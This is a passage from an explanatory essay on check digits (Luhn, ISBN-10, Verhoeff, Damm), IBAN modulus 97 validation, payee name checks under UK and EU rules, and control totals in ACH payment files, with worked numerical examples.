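| D(x) − x, modulo 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| D(x) + x, modulo 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The D(x) row contains every digit once, so any single wrong digit changes the total, whether or not the rule doubles that position. This works because the rule subtracts 9. Otherwise, a doubled 1 would give 2 and a doubled 6 would give 12, which end in the same digit. When Verhoeff tried plain doubling on the 12,112 real errors, it missed 671 of the single wrong digits, or 503 if he doubled the other set of positions, while Luhn's method missed none.

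Two neighbouring digits a and b, where the rule doubles b, contribute a + D(b) to the sum. If a clerk swaps them, they contribute b + D(a). The two contributions are equal modulo 10 when D(a) − a equals D(b) − b, and in the table this happens only for 0 and 9. Luhn's method therefore catches every adjacent transposition except those between 09 and 90.

A pair of equal digits contributes x + D(x) modulo 10, shown in the last row. The digits 2 and 5 both give 6, 3 and 6 both give 9, and 4 and 7 both give 2. The check therefore misses a twin error that replaces 22 with 55, 33 with 66 or 44 with 77, or the reverse.

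Luhn's method misses every jump transposition because it treats digits two places apart in the same way, so swapping them doesn't change the total. The number 79937298713, which swaps the 2 and the 3 of our example, also adds up to 70. Of the 12,112 real errors, Luhn's method missed 219, or 1.8%, including all 99 jump transpositions.

### Why modulo 10 leaves a gap

The failure to catch swaps between 09 and 90 was not an oversight by Luhn. The simplest check rules are weighted sums, which multiply each digit by a fixed weight, add the products and check the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. No weighted sum modulo 10 can catch both every single wrong digit and every swap of adjacent digits, and the proof takes two steps.

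Suppose somebody writes a′ instead of a in a position with weight w. The sum changes by w(a′ − a), and the check misses the error if this is a multiple of 10. If w is even, the check misses a difference of 5, such as 6 for 1. If w is a multiple of 5, it misses a difference of 2. To catch every wrong digit, each weight must therefore end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, all of which are odd.

If two neighbouring positions have weights v and w, swapping their digits a and b changes the sum from va + wb to vb + wa, a difference of (v − w)(b − a). Since v and w are both odd, v − w is even. If a and b differ by 5, the product is a multiple of 10 and the swap passes. Any weighted sum modulo 10 that catches all single wrong digits therefore misses 05 for 50, 16 for 61, 27 for 72, 38 for 83 and 49 for 94, in every pair of neighbouring positions.

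Luhn's subtraction of 9 means that his method is not strictly a weighted sum, and it misses only one of these 45 possible swaps. Verhoeff proves that one is the minimum for any rule that replaces each digit x by f(x) in one position and g(x) in the next, then adds the results modulo 10. To catch every single wrong digit, each list of replacements must contain all ten digits. As before, the rule catches every swap only if the ten differences g(x) − f(x) are all different modulo 10. They would then be the digits 0 to 9 in some order, and their sum would end in 5. But the f(x) and the g(x) each add up to 45, so the differences must add up to a multiple of 10. At least two digits must therefore share a difference, and the rule misses a swap of those two.

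Several authors had published similar arguments as proof that no single decimal check digit could catch both kinds of error. Verhoeff showed that these arguments apply only to rules that add modulo 10.

The same argument applies to digits two places apart, so a rule that adds modulo 10 must also miss at least one of the 45 possible jump transpositions. Luhn's method misses all 45. Verhoeff used a computer to search for better lists of replacements and found a rule that catches as many adjacent transpositions as Luhn's method (97.8%), but also 97.8% of twin errors and 95.6% of jump transpositions. These percentages assume that every possible swap is equally likely, which is not true of real errors. A. D. Colenbrander, an eye specialist at Leiden University who wanted a rule for a hospital's records, had already designed one almost as good.

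### ISBN-10 and the letter X

One way round the proof is to change the modulus. ISBN-10, the ten-character book number that publishers used before the current thirteen-digit one, multiplies the characters by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the sum must be a multiple of 11. For a book whose first nine digits are 080442957, the calculation is

(10 × 0) + (9 × 8) + (8 × 0) + (7 × 4) + (6 × 4) + (5 × 2) + (4 × 9) + (3 × 5) + (2 × 7) = 199

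The next multiple of 11 is 209, so the last character has to be worth 10. No single digit has that value, so the publisher prints an X, and the book's number is 080442957X.

The modulo 10 proof relied on 10 being 2 × 5, which allows two numbers that are not multiples of 10 to have a product that is. This cannot happen with 11 because it is prime. Changing a digit a with weight w to a′ changes the sum by w(a′ − a). Both factors are between 1 and 10 in size, so the change is never a multiple of 11 and the check catches the error. Swapping different digits a and b, with weights v and w, changes the sum by (v − w)(b − a). No two positions have the same weight, so the check also catches every swap, however far apart the digits are.

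ISBN-10 misses twin errors only in the fifth and sixth positions. Changing aa to bb changes the sum by (v + w)(b − a), where v and w are the weights of the two positions. The fifth and sixth positions have weights 6 and 5, which add up to 11, so the sum stays the same modulo 11. Verhoeff, who had pointed out this flaw in earlier codes with such weights, recommended using powers of 2 as weights, with every product reduced modulo 11. That rule catches all errors of the named types in the table of copying errors, except those that change three or more digits.

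The drawback is that the check digit needs an eleventh symbol, X. A numeric keypad has no X, and a database field that accepts only digits will reject it. An organisation can avoid issuing numbers that need an X, but it then loses about one number in eleven. With six digits, including the check digit, it could issue at most 90,910 numbers instead of 100,000. A bank that already has customers would have to change the account numbers of about one in eleven of them, which could cause new mistakes.

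Some organisations printed 0 when the check digit should have been 10, so that they didn't have to discard any numbers. Verhoeff wrote that "the remedy is worse than the disease", because a single wrong digit can then change the remainder from 0 to 10 and go unnoticed. Of the 12,112 real errors, a rule like ISBN-10's missed 97 when it had an eleventh symbol for 10, and 321 when 0 stood for both 0 and 10. The 321 included 175 single wrong digits, all of which the version with the eleventh symbol caught.

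### A calculation in which order matters

Verhoeff wanted a check digit that was always from 0 to 9 and still caught every adjacent transposition. Addition makes this hard because a + b equals b + a. An operation in which the order of the two digits matters would by itself detect many swaps.

His source was the pentagon. A cardboard pentagon fits back into its outline in ten ways. You can turn it by zero, one, two, three or four fifths of a full turn, either as it is or after flipping it over. Let the digits 0 to 4 stand for the turns and 5 to 9 for the flips. Any two movements in a row have the same result as some single movement, so any two digits combine to give a single digit. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and this one is non-commutative because the order of the movements matters. In the rules below, i and j are numbers from 0 to 4, and the additions and subtractions in the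 last column are modulo 5.

| First digit | Second digit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i | j | i + j |
| i | 5 + j | 5 + (i + j) |
| 5 + i | j | 5 + (i − j) |
| 5 + i | 5 + j | i − j |

If ∘ stands for combining, 1 ∘ 5 is 6 but 5 ∘ 1 is 9. Two turns give the same result in either order, though, so 1 ∘ 2 and 2 ∘ 1 are both 3. Combining a number's digits without changing them first therefore catches only two-thirds of adjacent transpositions.

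Verhoeff's remedy was to relabel the digits as well, by different amounts in different positions. One of his best relabellings is this.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

The usual version of the check works from right to left. It leaves the check digit unchanged, relabels the next digit once, the one after that twice, and so on. It then combines the results in the same order, and a valid number gives 0.

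In the number 2363, the final 3 is the check digit. The 6 is relabelled once, to 3; the other 3 twice, to 6 and then back to 3; and the 2 three times, to 7, then 0, then 1. Combining the digits from right to left gives 3 ∘ 3 = 1, then 1 ∘ 3 = 4, then 4 ∘ 1 = 0, so the number passes. If a clerk types 3263 instead, the 2 is relabelled only twice and ends as 0, while the 3 is relabelled three times and ends as 6. Combining them gives 3 ∘ 3 = 1, then 1 ∘ 0 = 1, then 1 ∘ 6 = 7, so the number fails.

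If f is the relabelling, the check catches every adjacent transposition as long as x ∘ f(y) never equals y ∘ f(x) for two different digits x and y. Verhoeff tried and failed to design a check based on the pentagon in 1955, and invented a more complicated one instead. He later used a computer to find, in 90 seconds, that 34,040 of the 3,628,800 possible relabellings satisfy the transposition condition. The relabelling above also catches 95.6% of twin errors, 94.2% of jump transpositions and 95.3% of phonetic errors, again assuming that all errors of each type are equally likely.

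### Damm's table

In his 2004 doctoral thesis, H. Michael Damm replaced both the pentagon and the relabelling with a single table. The computer starts with 0 as its running digit. For each digit of the number, it looks up the entry in the running digit's row and that digit's column, and this entry becomes the new running digit.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
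| **0** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **1** | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| **2** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| **3** | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **4** | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| **5** | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| **6** | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **7** | 8 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
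| **8** | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **9** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

For 572, row 0 and column 5 give 9, row 9 and column 7 give 7, and row 7 and column 2 give 4. The last running digit, 4, is the check digit, so the full number is 5724. Because the table's diagonal contains only zeros, processing all four digits gives 0. If a clerk types 7524 instead, the running digit goes from 0 to 6, 2, 0 and 5, so the number fails the check.

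The table catches any error in a single digit because each row and each column contains every digit exactly once. A wrong digit leads to a different entry in the same row, so the running digit becomes wrong. At each later step, the correct and incorrect calculations use the same column but different rows, and since no column repeats a digit, their running digits stay different. To catch transpositions, the table must also satisfy Damm's condition that, from any starting row, looking up x and then y never gives the same result as looking up y and then x, unless x and y are equal. Damm later proved that such tables exist for every size except 2 and 6.

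Damm's table still misses other errors. The numbers 1124, 6624 and 8824 all have the correct check digit, so misreading the 11 in 1124 as 66 or 88 goes undetected.

No known method using a single decimal check digit catches all single wrong digits, adjacent transpositions and twin errors in numbers of ordinary length. Verhoeff found methods that do so for three-digit numbers, including the check digit. *Length 3 Check Digit Codes with Grouped Tags and Disjoint Coding Applications* (Dunning, 2023) described the four-digit case as an open question. If such a four-digit code existed, fixing its first digit at each value from 0 to 9 would give ten three-digit codes with the same property. No two of them could share a number, because then two valid four-digit numbers would differ only in their first digit. In 2023 Dunning knew of no two such codes without a number in common. *Totally Disjoint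 3-Digit Decimal Check Digit Codes* (Dunning, 2025) presents three, but a four-digit code would need ten.

### The schemes on real errors

Verhoeff worried that frequently repeated mistakes were distorting his comparison, so he removed the duplicates and ran the test again. He also removed single wrong digits, which all five rules below catch, leaving 2,136 errors. The test does not include Damm's table, which came later.

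| Rule | Missed among 1,665 errors in two digits | Missed among 471 errors in three or more digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of digits, modulo 10 | 1,235 | 67 |
| Luhn's method | 151 | 50 |
| Modulus 11, weights as in ISBN-10 | 57 | 35 |
| Modulus 11, weights from powers of 2 | 35 | 38 |
| Pentagon with the relabelling above | 51 | 53 |

In the middle column, the pentagon scheme missed a third as many errors in two digits as Luhn's method, and slightly fewer than the ISBN-10 rule, without needing an X. In the last column, the four better rules perform similarly, and the pentagon scheme has no advantage over Luhn's method. Errors in three or more digits mostly follow no pattern that a designer could plan for.

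The differences between the good schemes are also small compared with the gain from using any check digit. On the full set of 12,112 errors, Luhn's method caught 98.2% and the ISBN-10 rule caught 99.2%. This helps explain why card issuers could reasonably keep a 1960 method with known gaps.

### Arbitrary wrong numbers

A wrong number may be unrelated to the right one because somebody copied the wrong line or made it up. With one decimal check digit, exactly one last digit is valid for each choice of the other digits, so 10ⁿ⁻¹ of the 10ⁿ possible n-digit numbers are valid, and an arbitrary wrong number passes with a probability of about 1 in 10. With modulus 11 and an X, only one of the eleven possible last characters is correct, so the probability is 1 in 11.

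The choice of scheme does not affect this rate, because every rule with one decimal check digit accepts the same share of numbers. A designer can only choose which numbers are valid, and a good choice ensures that the most common errors never turn one valid number into another.

Any rule with one check digit that catches all single wrong digits misses exactly 1 in 9 of the errors that change both digits in a given pair of positions. Two digits of a valid number can both be wrong in 9 × 9 = 81 ways. For each of the nine wrong digits in the first position, exactly one digit in the second makes the number valid again. That digit cannot be the original one, because then the rule would have missed a single wrong digit. The rule therefore misses 9 of the 81 errors. In 5724, for example, Damm's table catches the swap of 57 to 75 but misses the errors that change 57 to 03, 11, 20, 39, 42, 66, 74,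 88 or 95.

By the same counting, 72 of the 729 ways to get three particular digits wrong pass the check, which is already close to 1 in 10. Results on real errors were close to this prediction: a rule that missed 1 in 10 would have missed about 47 of the 471 errors in three or more digits, while Luhn's method missed 50 and the pentagon scheme missed 53.

If somebody invents ten account numbers at random, each with a 1 in 10 chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 1 in 10 rate assumes that whoever invented the number ignored the rule. Changing one digit of a genuine number always makes it fail, while a person, program or language model that knows the rule and works out the check digit will always produce a number that passes.

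Correcting a failed number by guesswork is also dangerous. If an 11-digit number fails Luhn's check, changing one digit can make it pass in exactly eleven ways, one for each position, and at most one is right. Codes with more check digits can find and correct a single wrong digit, but they may turn some other error into a valid wrong number. According to Verhoeff, the designers of the Dutch population register's code let it correct single wrong digits but deliberately left transpositions uncorrected.

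A wrong number that passes the check does damage only if it has been issued to someone. If an organisation has issued 1 in 100 of its valid numbers, an arbitrary wrong number reaches a real account about once in 1,000 times. The other wrong numbers that pass the check fail later, when the computer finds no such account. Numbers issued in sequence give less protection, because a slip in one of the last digits often produces another number in use.

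No check digit can catch an error that produces a genuine number, such as the payment to Northfield Tiles, whose account number was genuine. Verhoeff calls such errors immune, and he imagines a system with 100 errors a day, 50 of them immune. One check digit lets through about 5 of the other 50, which leaves 55 undetected errors, and a second reduces this only to 50.5. Two check digits modulo 97, which banks use for international account numbers, let through about 1 arbitrary number in 97, but they cannot catch the 50 immune errors either. Verhoeff thought the true share of immune errors mattered more than the total share of unrelated numbers, but he had no figure for it.

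## IBANs: correct check digits, wrong account

An International Bank Account Number (IBAN) consists of a country code, two check digits and the customer's domestic account number. The check digits follow a modulus 97 rule, which catches far more copying errors than any single-digit rule. The rule doesn't catch a payer entering somebody else's genuine number, so regulators in Britain and the EU now require banks to compare the account number with the payee's name.

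### A specimen from Belgium

SWIFT's *IBAN Registry* (2024) gives the IBAN format and a specimen number for each of 87 countries and territories. SWIFT, which runs the network banks use to send each other payment messages, keeps the registry for ISO, the international standards body. Belgium's specimen is BE68 5390 0754 7034. BE stands for Belgium, 68 is the pair of check digits, and the rest is the domestic account number 539-0075470-34 without its hyphens.

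ISO's *Financial services — International bank account number (IBAN)* (2020) lets countries keep their own numbering, up to 30 characters, inside the IBAN, as long as each country fixes one length. Belgian IBANs always have 16 characters and German ones 22, so a program can reject a number with a missing digit by counting its characters. A fixed length would have exposed the missing zero in the Hyderabad transfer, but India is not in the registry.

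The check itself takes three steps.

| Step | Result for the specimen |
|---|---|
| Move the first four characters to the end | 539007547034BE68 |
| Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35 | 539007547034111468 |
| Divide by 97 and keep the remainder | 1 |

The number is valid if the remainder is 1. A pocket calculator can do the division in pieces. The first nine digits, 539007547, leave a remainder of 81. Putting 81 in front of the next seven digits gives 810341114, which leaves 10. Putting 10 in front of the last two digits gives 1068, which is 11 × 97 + 1.

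To create the check digits, the bank does the same calculation with 00 in their place. Here that leaves a remainder of 30, so the check digits are 98 − 30 = 68. Under the standard, only the bank that keeps the account may create them.

### Which slips modulus 97 catches

If a clerk swaps the 7 and the 5 and types BE68 5390 0574 7034, the remainder is 8 and the payment screen rejects the number. The check catches every swap of two different digits and every single wrong digit. It catches single wrong digits because, as with ISBN-10, the modulus is prime. Swapping digits a and b that stand n places apart changes the number by (a − b)(10ⁿ − 1), times a power of ten. This is a multiple of 97 only if 10ⁿ − 1 is, which first happens when n is 96, and no IBAN is that long, even after its letters are converted to digits.

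An IBAN with two wrong digits can still pass the check. If the digits are neighbours, they form a number from 0 to 99, and the error passes only if it changes that number by exactly 97. This happens only when somebody writes 97 for 00, 98 for 01 or 99 for 02, or the reverse. Those are six of the 8,100 ways to get both digits wrong, whereas the best single check digit misses 1 in 9. The check misses more errors when the digits are two places apart, 204 of 8,100 or about 1 in 40. Writing 140 for 043, for example, adds exactly 97.

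Vielhuber, in *About the robustness of the IBAN*, gives a pair of German numbers that differ in this way, DE89 2073 0001 0012 3456 74 and DE89 2073 0098 0012 3456 74. Both pass the check, and he notes that both bank codes, 20730001 and 20730098, exist. A payer who made this unlikely slip would send money to a different bank.

An arbitrary wrong string has a 1 in 100 chance of passing the check, compared with 1 in 10 for a single check digit, because only one of the 100 possible pairs of check digits, between 02 and 98, is correct for each account number. A program that tests only the remainder also accepts 00, 01 and 99 in place of 97, 98 and 02, which raises the chance to 1 in 97. The 2020 edition of the standard added a note on the permitted range to prevent this.

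The IBAN check does not always catch errors that a domestic check misses. Portuguese account numbers already ended in two check digits based on 97, as Atractor's *Type of errors detected by NIB scheme* explains. All valid Portuguese account numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 97, so they all get the same IBAN check digits, and every Portuguese IBAN begins with PT50. Any miscopied account number that passes the domestic check will therefore pass the IBAN check too.

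Atractor, a Portuguese association that promotes mathematics, concludes that we are very unlikely to receive money through other people's mistakes. That is true of mistakes in copying digits.

### A valid number for the wrong account

A valid but wrong identifier is a genuine number that belongs to someone other than the intended payee. Payers usually get one by choosing the wrong saved payee, as the customer's clerk did with Northfield Tiles. They may also copy the line above in a spreadsheet, or use an invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details. In the ledger, paying the wrong supplier is an error of commission.

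Verhoeff called these errors immune. The IBAN of Northfield Tiles leaves a remainder of 1, and so passes the check, even when the customer meant to pay a timber supplier.

Check digits do not hinder fraud either. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Check character systems* (2003), which defines the modulus 97 rule and several others, covers errors that people make when they copy or type, and expressly excludes systems for detecting deliberate falsification. A fraudster does not need to falsify a number anyway, because he can open an account, or use the account of someone who passes the money on for him, and the bank will supply an IBAN with correct check digits.

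Payers have usually had to give a name along with the account number, so banks already had the redundancy needed to catch many of these errors. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) explain that under earlier EU law, banks did not have to verify the name, and only the account identifier determined whether they had executed a payment correctly. A bank that sent money for "Northfield Timber" to an account in another name had therefore executed the payment correctly, as long as the account number matched the payment order.

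### Comparing the name with the number

Britain acted first, in August 2019, when its Payment Systems Regulator ordered the largest banks to introduce Confirmation of Payee, which checks the payee's name against the sort code and account number used for British domestic payments. According to Electronic Payments International, the six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of bank transfers, had fully introduced it by 30 June 2020. The regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) then directed about 400 more firms to offer it.

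The EU's Instant Payments Regulation requires a similar check, called verification of payee. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025, and banks in the other member states must do so by 9 July 2027. The check covers ordinary euro transfers as well as instant ones, but it is more urgent for instant payments because the receiving bank has ten seconds to credit the money, which leaves little time to recall a mistake.

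When a payer enters a name and an IBAN, the payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the name with the one in its records and returns a result. The payer's bank must show the result before it lets the payer authorise the payment, and it must not charge for the service. European Central Bank guidance lists the possible results as "match", "close match", "no match" and "other".

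After a match, the payer can go ahead. After a close match, the payer's bank shows the name on the account, so the payer can judge whether "J. Müller" is the Jürgen Mueller on the invoice. If there is no match, the bank warns that the money might go to an account not held by the intended payee. The regulation does not require the bank to reveal whose account it is, and doing so would let anyone with an account number find out who holds it. "Other" covers checks the banks could not complete. The British equivalent is "unavailable", which The Payments Association, a trade body, says can result from a timeout, a customer opting out or an account that does not exist.

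Under the regulation, none of these answers may prevent the payer from authorising the transfer, so a payer who sees "no match" may correct the details, telephone the supplier, cancel or pay anyway. A bank that has carried out the check properly is not liable if the money goes to the wrong person because the payer gave the wrong IBAN. If the payer's bank failed to do the check and the money went astray as a result, the bank must refund the payer and can claim compensation from the receiving bank if that bank was at fault.

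### Which wrong payments the name reveals

The name check tests an invariant involving a second record, kept by the receiving bank. It works when the payer got the payee's name and account number from different places.

| What happens | Name given | Name on the account | Modulus 97 | Name check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk mistypes one digit | Northfield Timber | | fails | not reached |
| A fraudster puts his own IBAN on the invoice | Northfield Timber | R. Dale | passes | no match |
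| The clerk types the right name and pastes the IBAN of Northfield Tiles | Northfield Timber | Northfield Tiles | passes | close match or no match |
| The clerk picks Northfield Tiles from the saved payees | Northfield Tiles | Northfield Tiles | passes | match |
| A fraudster gives both his IBAN and the name on it | R. Dale | R. Dale | passes | match |
| The clerk pays the right supplier, whose account is in its owner's name | Northfield Timber | P. Harlow Ltd | passes | no match |

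When a clerk chooses the wrong saved payee, the name and number change together and still agree, so the name check misses the error. In Britain the bank may not repeat the check at all. IBS Intelligence describes it as a service for customers setting up a new payee, and Northfield Tiles passed when somebody first saved it. To catch the error, the clerk would have to compare the payee with a record of whom the company owes, such as the invoice, which neither bank has.

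The name check still makes fraud harder, because a fraudster who tells the victim to pay R. Dale is less convincing than one who pretends that the account belongs to the supplier. He can also register a company with a name close to the supplier's and hope that a close match reassures the victim.

### Evidence that the checks work

The British regulator found that the first phase of its check had reduced accidentally misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in scams in which fraudsters trick people into sending money, according to Vixio, a trade publication. Losses from those scams still reached £355 million in the first half of 2021, a year after the big banks had introduced the check, and overtook losses from card fraud (Payment Systems Regulator, 2021). Losses might have been higher without the check, but knowing that requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise,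 not just the total. Fraudsters could also have moved to accounts at firms that did not yet offer the check, which would make it look more effective at the participating banks than it was overall.

Later figures mostly measure use. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that over 320 organisations offer the check, covering more than 99% of payments through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers. It also reports that customers trigger over 2 million checks a day. The regulator calls the service a significant success in preventing fraud, but doesn't say how many payments the check stopped or corrected, so these figures don't show how large the effect is.

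Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by around 21% afterwards, or £73 million a year. The regulator commissioned that evaluation. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) covers only reimbursement and the publication of firms' fraud data, so the 21% fall should not be credited to name checking.

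The EU may be slow to produce better data. The regulation requires banks to report their charges and the share of payments they reject because of financial sanctions, and the European Commission must evaluate both by October 2028. It does not require banks to count "no match" answers, or how often payers went ahead after one. Without those counts, the official returns cannot show how many wrong payments the new check prevents.

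### Ignored warnings and trading names

The last row of the table on Northfield shows a correct payment that produces a warning. This is a common problem for businesses, because the name on a shop front or invoice may differ from the name on the bank account. The regulation accepts either a company's commercial or its legal name as the name of the payee, but the receiving bank can only compare against the names it has on file. The regulation also mentions accents, transliterations from other alphabets and differences between everyday and official names as reasons why a correct name may only almost match. It sets no threshold for how close a match must be. The Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025), an industry body's note, covers who decides the result and the practical problems that can distort it.

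False warnings make true ones easier to ignore. Suppose that 100 payments in a million are going to the wrong account and the check flags them all, but it also flags 2% of the correct ones. Payers would see about 20,100 warnings, of which only about 1 in 200 would be justified. These figures are invented, but wrong payments are rare, so false warnings will outnumber true ones even if the check rarely flags a correct payment. After the stationery shop's owner has correctly paid Calder Paper three times despite a "no match" warning, she has little reason to stop when the same warning appears on the fourth payment, for which a fraudster has changed the IBAN on the invoice.

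She could avoid this by telephoning Calder Paper once, on a number she already had, and saving the name that appears on its account. The bank would then return a match until somebody changed the IBAN. The regulation also lets the payer give a company's tax number or its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies, instead of the name. Such a code has no spelling variants, but it works only if the payer's bank provides a field for it and the receiving bank has it on file.

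Companies that pay many suppliers at once may not see the warnings. The EU regulation lets business customers opt out of verification when they submit several payment orders as one package, though their bank must tell them of the risk and let them opt back in at any time. A company that has opted out sends its supplier payments without any check that names match account numbers, unless it does the check itself before submitting the file.

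## Control totals in bank payment files

A company that pays many suppliers at once sends its bank all the payments in a single file. Control totals test the file as a whole, so they can show that a payment is missing or appears twice. Check digits and name checks cannot show this because they test each payment separately. Clerks used control totals for punched cards before banks exchanged files, and American payment files still use them in much the same way.

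### Adding up the slips first

*Business Systems With Punched Card Data Processing and System/3 Model 10* (Crawford, 1973) follows a batch of 169 invoices through a data processing department. A slip attached to the batch gives the number of invoices. The receiving clerk counts them, adds up the invoice totals on an adding machine and attaches the printed tape to them. Operators punch one card for each item on each invoice, leaving out the invoice totals. An accounting machine adds up the item amounts on the cards and prints a subtotal for each invoice and a grand total, which should equal the total on the tape.

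The tape comes from the invoice totals and the cards from the items, so the comparison can catch a supplier's addition errors as well as typing errors. When the figures differ, the clerk compares each subtotal with its invoice to find the one that disagrees, then checks that invoice item by item.

Sometimes the cards are right and the total on the tape is wrong. Van Ness writes in *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing* (1962) that inaccurate totals from other departments are the biggest problem in this kind of checking. For payroll, he recommends checking the tapes against each other before sending them. Total gross pay minus total taxes and other deductions must equal total net pay.

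### Counts, amounts, hash totals and run-to-run totals

A record count is the number of records in a batch. It shows that a record is missing or repeated but, as Crawford points out, not which one. An amount total is the sum of the amounts in the batch.

A hash total is a sum that has no meaning of its own. In Van Ness's example, a parts list has 20 screws, 100 feet of wire and 50 gallons of paint, which add up to 170. If the cards later add up to 165, somebody has lost or changed a quantity. IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961) uses the term for totals of account numbers and other codes. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong adds that hash totals can show whether anybody has altered, added or deleted inputs. They can show an alteration only if it is in the field being added up.

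A run-to-run total links one processing run to the next. In Van Ness's inventory example, the old cards show 26,721 units on hand, and the day's transactions add 900 and remove 200, so the new cards must add up to 27,421. If an operator lost some of the cards between the two runs, the total would be different. Staff at the IRS, the US tax authority, still must balance the records or amounts going into a run against those coming out before they start the next one.

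GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, which US government auditors use, lists the completeness, accuracy and validity of transactions and data as the three objectives of controls built into software. Record counts and run-to-run totals mainly help with completeness. An amount total or a hash total also helps with accuracy, but only for the field it adds up. None of these totals helps with validity, because they can all match even when the data includes an invoice for goods that nobody ordered.

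### The control records in an ACH file

American companies pay wages and bills through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network for transfers between US bank accounts. It handled about 30 billion payments in 2022, according to The Clearing House (2023), which operates the network alongside the Federal Reserve.

An ACH file is a text file in which the first character of each line shows the record type. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, describes the main types in its *ACH File Overview*. A line beginning with 6 records a payment and gives the receiver's name and account number, the amount, and whether it is a debit or a credit. A line beginning with 7 gives further details of that payment. The control records are the 8 line that closes each batch and the 9 line that closes the file.

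Thomson Reuters' *ACH file* lists the fields of the 8 line, including four totals.

| Field | Positions in the line | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Entry/addenda count | 5–10 | Number of 6 and 7 lines in the batch |
| Entry hash | 11–20 | Sum of the receiving banks' routing numbers |
| Total debits | 21–32 | Sum of all amounts taken from receivers' accounts |
| Total credits | 33–44 | Sum of all amounts paid into receivers' accounts |

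Unlike the two columns of a trial balance, the debit and credit totals don't have to be equal. A batch that only pays suppliers has a debit total of zero.

A routing number is a nine-digit number that identifies a US bank, and its last digit is a check digit. The hash adds up the routing numbers using only their first eight digits, according to Treasury Software, which sells programs for making these files. If the sum has more than ten digits, which can happen only in a batch of more than 100 payments, the program keeps the last ten.

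The 9 line totals the control records of all the batches and counts the batches, according to Moov's *Sequence of records and description*. If a whole batch goes missing, its control record goes with it. The remaining batches still agree with their own control records, so only the 9 line shows the loss.

A payment file's totals can't reveal that the whole file is missing, because they are lost with it. IBM's 1961 manual describes a remedy for lost batches of paper that would also work for payment files. The sending department numbers each batch and attaches a ticket, which the receiving department signs and returns. If a ticket doesn't come back, the sender knows the batch may be lost.

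### A batch of four payments

Suppose a bakery in Ohio pays four suppliers. The routing numbers below are invented, but their check digits, shown after the hyphen, are correct.

| Payee | Routing number | Account number | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge Flour | 41000723-7 | 20718834 | $1,840.00 |
| Marlow Dairy | 43102056-5 | 5530917 | $967.80 |
| Tern Packaging | 52100416-1 | 880142605 | $2,310.75 |
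| Osgood Repairs | 55011294-3 | 31469072 | $480.00 |

The entry hash is

41,000,723 + 43,102,056 + 52,100,416 + 55,011,294 = 191,214,489

and the amounts add up to $5,598.55. The batch has no 7 lines, so the 8 line gives a count of 4, debits of zero, credits of $5,598.55 and a hash of 0191214489.

Suppose something damages the batch after the software has written the 8 line. The bank recalculates the totals from the payment lines it receives and compares them with the 8 line. The next table shows the recalculated totals in each case, with changed totals in bold.

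| Damage | Count | Credits | Entry hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5,598.55 | 191,214,489 |
| The payment to Osgood Repairs is missing | **3** | **5,118.55** | **136,203,195** |
| The payment to Marlow Dairy appears twice | **5** | **6,566.35** | **234,316,545** |
| Tern Packaging's amount is 2,130.75 | 4 | **5,418.55** | 191,214,489 |
| Ridge Flour's routing number is 41000273-7 | 4 | 5,598.55 | **191,214,039** |
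| Ridge Flour and Marlow Dairy have each other's amounts | 4 | 5,598.55 | 191,214,489 |
| Ridge Flour's amount is 1,480.00 and Osgood's is 840.00 | 4 | 5,598.55 | 191,214,489 |
| Osgood's account number is 31469027 | 4 | 5,598.55 | 191,214,489 |

Together, the totals can give more information about an error than a count alone. If the payment to Osgood Repairs is missing, the entry count is short by one, the dollar total by $480.00, and the routing number total by 55,011,294. That last figure is the routing number of Osgood's bank without its check digit, so the bakery knows which payment to look for. If two payments were missing, the bakery would know only the sum of their amounts and the sum of their routing numbers, and would have to work out which pair fits.

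The wrong routing number in the table still passes the check-digit test, a weighted sum modulo 10, because the swapped digits, 7 and 2, differ by 5. The swap changes the hash by 450, so the bank still rejects the batch.

The hash is also useful when many payments are for the same amount, as in a payroll. Suppose a company pays each of its drivers $900, and the file lists one driver twice and leaves out another. The count and the credit total are both correct, but the hash is wrong unless the two drivers use the same bank.

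### Why swaps and offsetting errors pass

If payment *i* has amount aᵢ and routing number rᵢ, the bank compares three sums for a batch of credits:

- the number of payment lines (plus any 7 lines)
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄
- r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄

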